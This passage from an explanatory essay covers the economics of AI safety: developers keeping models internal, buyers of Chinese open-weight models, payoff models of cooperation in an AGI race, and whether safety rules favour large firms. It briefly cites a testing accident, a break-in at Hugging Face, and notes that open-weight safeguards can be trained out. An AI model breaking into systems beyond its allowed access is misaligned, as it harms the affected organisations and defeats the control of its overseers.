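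### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can also keep training but not release the result. In November 2026, the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their strongest internal models could ever be released safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, others wanted training to stop, and employees were debating whether to keep future models in-house. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic also did not rule out holding models back, but noted that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

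The companies lose sales by withholding a model, but they can still use it themselves. Choi and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a laboratory with better internal models makes faster progress on the next ones. A company that keeps its best model to itself can therefore protect the public from misuse while gaining ground on its rivals in the race to AGI. The public remains exposed to accidents during testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

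Nobody outside the companies can say whether one followed the other's example. The reports rely on unnamed employees, and neither company has published how much revenue it is giving up. Customers can't reward a decision they never hear about, so a developer that wants credit for withholding a model has to announce that the model exists, and cynics may again dismiss the announcement as marketing.

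### What buyers of open-weight models pay for

While leading American developers debated holding back, many of their potential customers were turning to cheaper suppliers. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) covers a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees. The report found that American companies, from start-ups to Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It lists low cost, easy customisation and good performance as the models' attractions.

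Careful training is not on that list. This is only weak evidence that buyers don't care about it, because the report gives examples of adopters without surveying their reasons, and it was written to warn of a security risk. Some companies may also choose open-weight models for other kinds of safety. A bank that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send customers' data to anyone, and no supplier can change the model overnight, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025.

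Cheap substitutes still make restraint harder to sustain. In the earlier subscription example, a developer needed a margin of about $5.26 to stay cautious when buyers had a 1% chance of discovering each lapse. If a downloadable model of similar quality keeps the developer from charging more than $3 above cost, the developer's promise of caution is no longer credible. At a 10% chance of discovery, the required margin is only $0.53, so the promise remains credible despite the competition. Price competition therefore does the most damage to the safety properties that customers find hardest to observe.

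An open-weight developer also has less to lose when something goes wrong. It earns little or nothing from many of its users, so they can't punish it by cancelling. It can't withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded, and anyone with the skills can train the safeguards out. Customers can, however, add their own safety training, though the firms Tsoy describes do so only against accidents that cost them money.

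### Cooperation between competitors

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that customers, courts and regulators normally give companies reason to make safe products, but that these pressures may be too weak or too slow for AI. Competition can then lead companies to invest less in safety than they would all prefer. The paper was written before chatbots became a mass market, when Askell and Brundage worked at OpenAI.

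They treat cooperation as a choice between taking care and cutting corners without knowing what a competitor will do. Let p be the chance that the competitor is careful. A company does better by being careful when

p·CC + (1 − p)·CD > p·DC + (1 − p)·DD

In each pair of letters, the first is the company's own choice and the second is its competitor's. C means being careful (cooperating) and D means cutting corners (defecting). Askell and colleagues identify five things that make cooperation more likely, each of which changes one term: more trust (p), a larger benefit when both companies are careful (CC), less harm from being the only careful company (CD), a smaller advantage from being the only careless one (DC), and a worse result when both are careless (DD).

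In the table of the two firms racing for AGI, trust alone does not make care the better choice. A firm certain that its rival will be careful still earns $51 billion by speeding up and only $45 billion by being careful. Suppose something, such as an agreement to share some of the winner's profits, reduces the only fast firm's earnings from $51 billion to $43 billion. Care is then the better choice if the firm thinks its rival is at least 75% likely to be careful too. In that case, outside inspections or shared incident reports could change the firm's decision by showing how careful its rival is.

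A binding rule works even if the firms don't trust each other. If both firms would pay a penalty of $8 billion for speeding up, each would do better by being careful whatever the other did. Each would earn $45 billion instead of the $40 billion it would earn in the race, and neither would pay the penalty. This is the case for common rules, and it explains why a selfish company might ask a government to regulate it. The university account of the AGI model quotes Bueno de Mesquita making this point about AI executives who warn of disaster, call for regulation and keep investing. The rules don't have to be perfect, but the firms have to expect someone to enforce them.

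UChicago Harris also describes a second route, in which one firm credibly commits to going slower and its competitors slow down in response. That can't happen in the table, where going faster is always the better choice, but it can when firms choose from a range of speeds and have less reason to hurry if a rival slows down. Anthropic's revised policy is based on the opposite prediction, that careless competitors would take the lead. OpenAI's August pause is one observation in favour of Anthropic's view, though it lasted only two weeks and was hardly a commitment to go slower for good.

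A company can avoid some of the risk of acting alone by promising to be as careful as its competitors, as Anthropic now does in part. But it then has to know how careful they are, and the most important kind of restraint can't be seen in ordinary use. Independent verifiers with access to training records would therefore help companies cooperate, as well as help customers choose between them.

Pinter's model also supports coordination between firms. If every firm spends more on checking its AI agents, they do more useful work, which raises wages and makes that work a little less profitable. This partly undoes the benefit. A small coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to checking can still leave people better off because it lowers the risk that all firms share, a benefit that no single firm counts in its own profit.

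### Do common rules protect the companies that ask for them?

Opponents of such rules often accuse large developers of using safety to keep out competitors. The accusation has a sound economic basis, since many compliance costs don't depend on a company's size. If an audit and the staff to support it cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion and 40% for one with sales of $50 million. The large company might welcome the rule even if it did nothing for safety.

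European privacy law provides some evidence of this effect. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied websites' use of outside technology suppliers when the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. Websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for European users but mostly kept the biggest ones, and the supplier market became 17% more concentrated. The regulation reduced data sharing, as intended, but it also strengthened the largest suppliers.

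The fact that a company benefits from a rule doesn't make the rule good or bad. In the example with the $8 billion penalty, both firms profit from the rule and the risk of disaster falls from 20% to 10%. It would count against the companies if they supported costs that fall mainly on newcomers while opposing costs that grow with a developer's size or with the danger of its models. The FRONTIER Act's verification requirement would apply only to the very largest developers, so it is hard to describe as a barrier to start-ups. Exempting smaller companies has a drawback, though, because they can release dangerous models too.

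Private agreements between developers deserve more suspicion than public rules. Two companies that agree to delay their products are restricting supply as a cartel does, and American antitrust law generally forbids such agreements between competitors. The companies could defend an agreement about safety tests more easily than one about release dates. But customers would have trouble telling whether a delay protected the public or just kept the price of older models high.

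Reducing the number of developers would be the most direct way to slow a race. Dziuda suggests policies that limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and progress. Such policies would strongly favour existing leaders. Having fewer developers would also raise prices and reduce variety. The result that Collina and colleagues prove depends on variety, because a user can't correct for a bias that two models share by switching between them.
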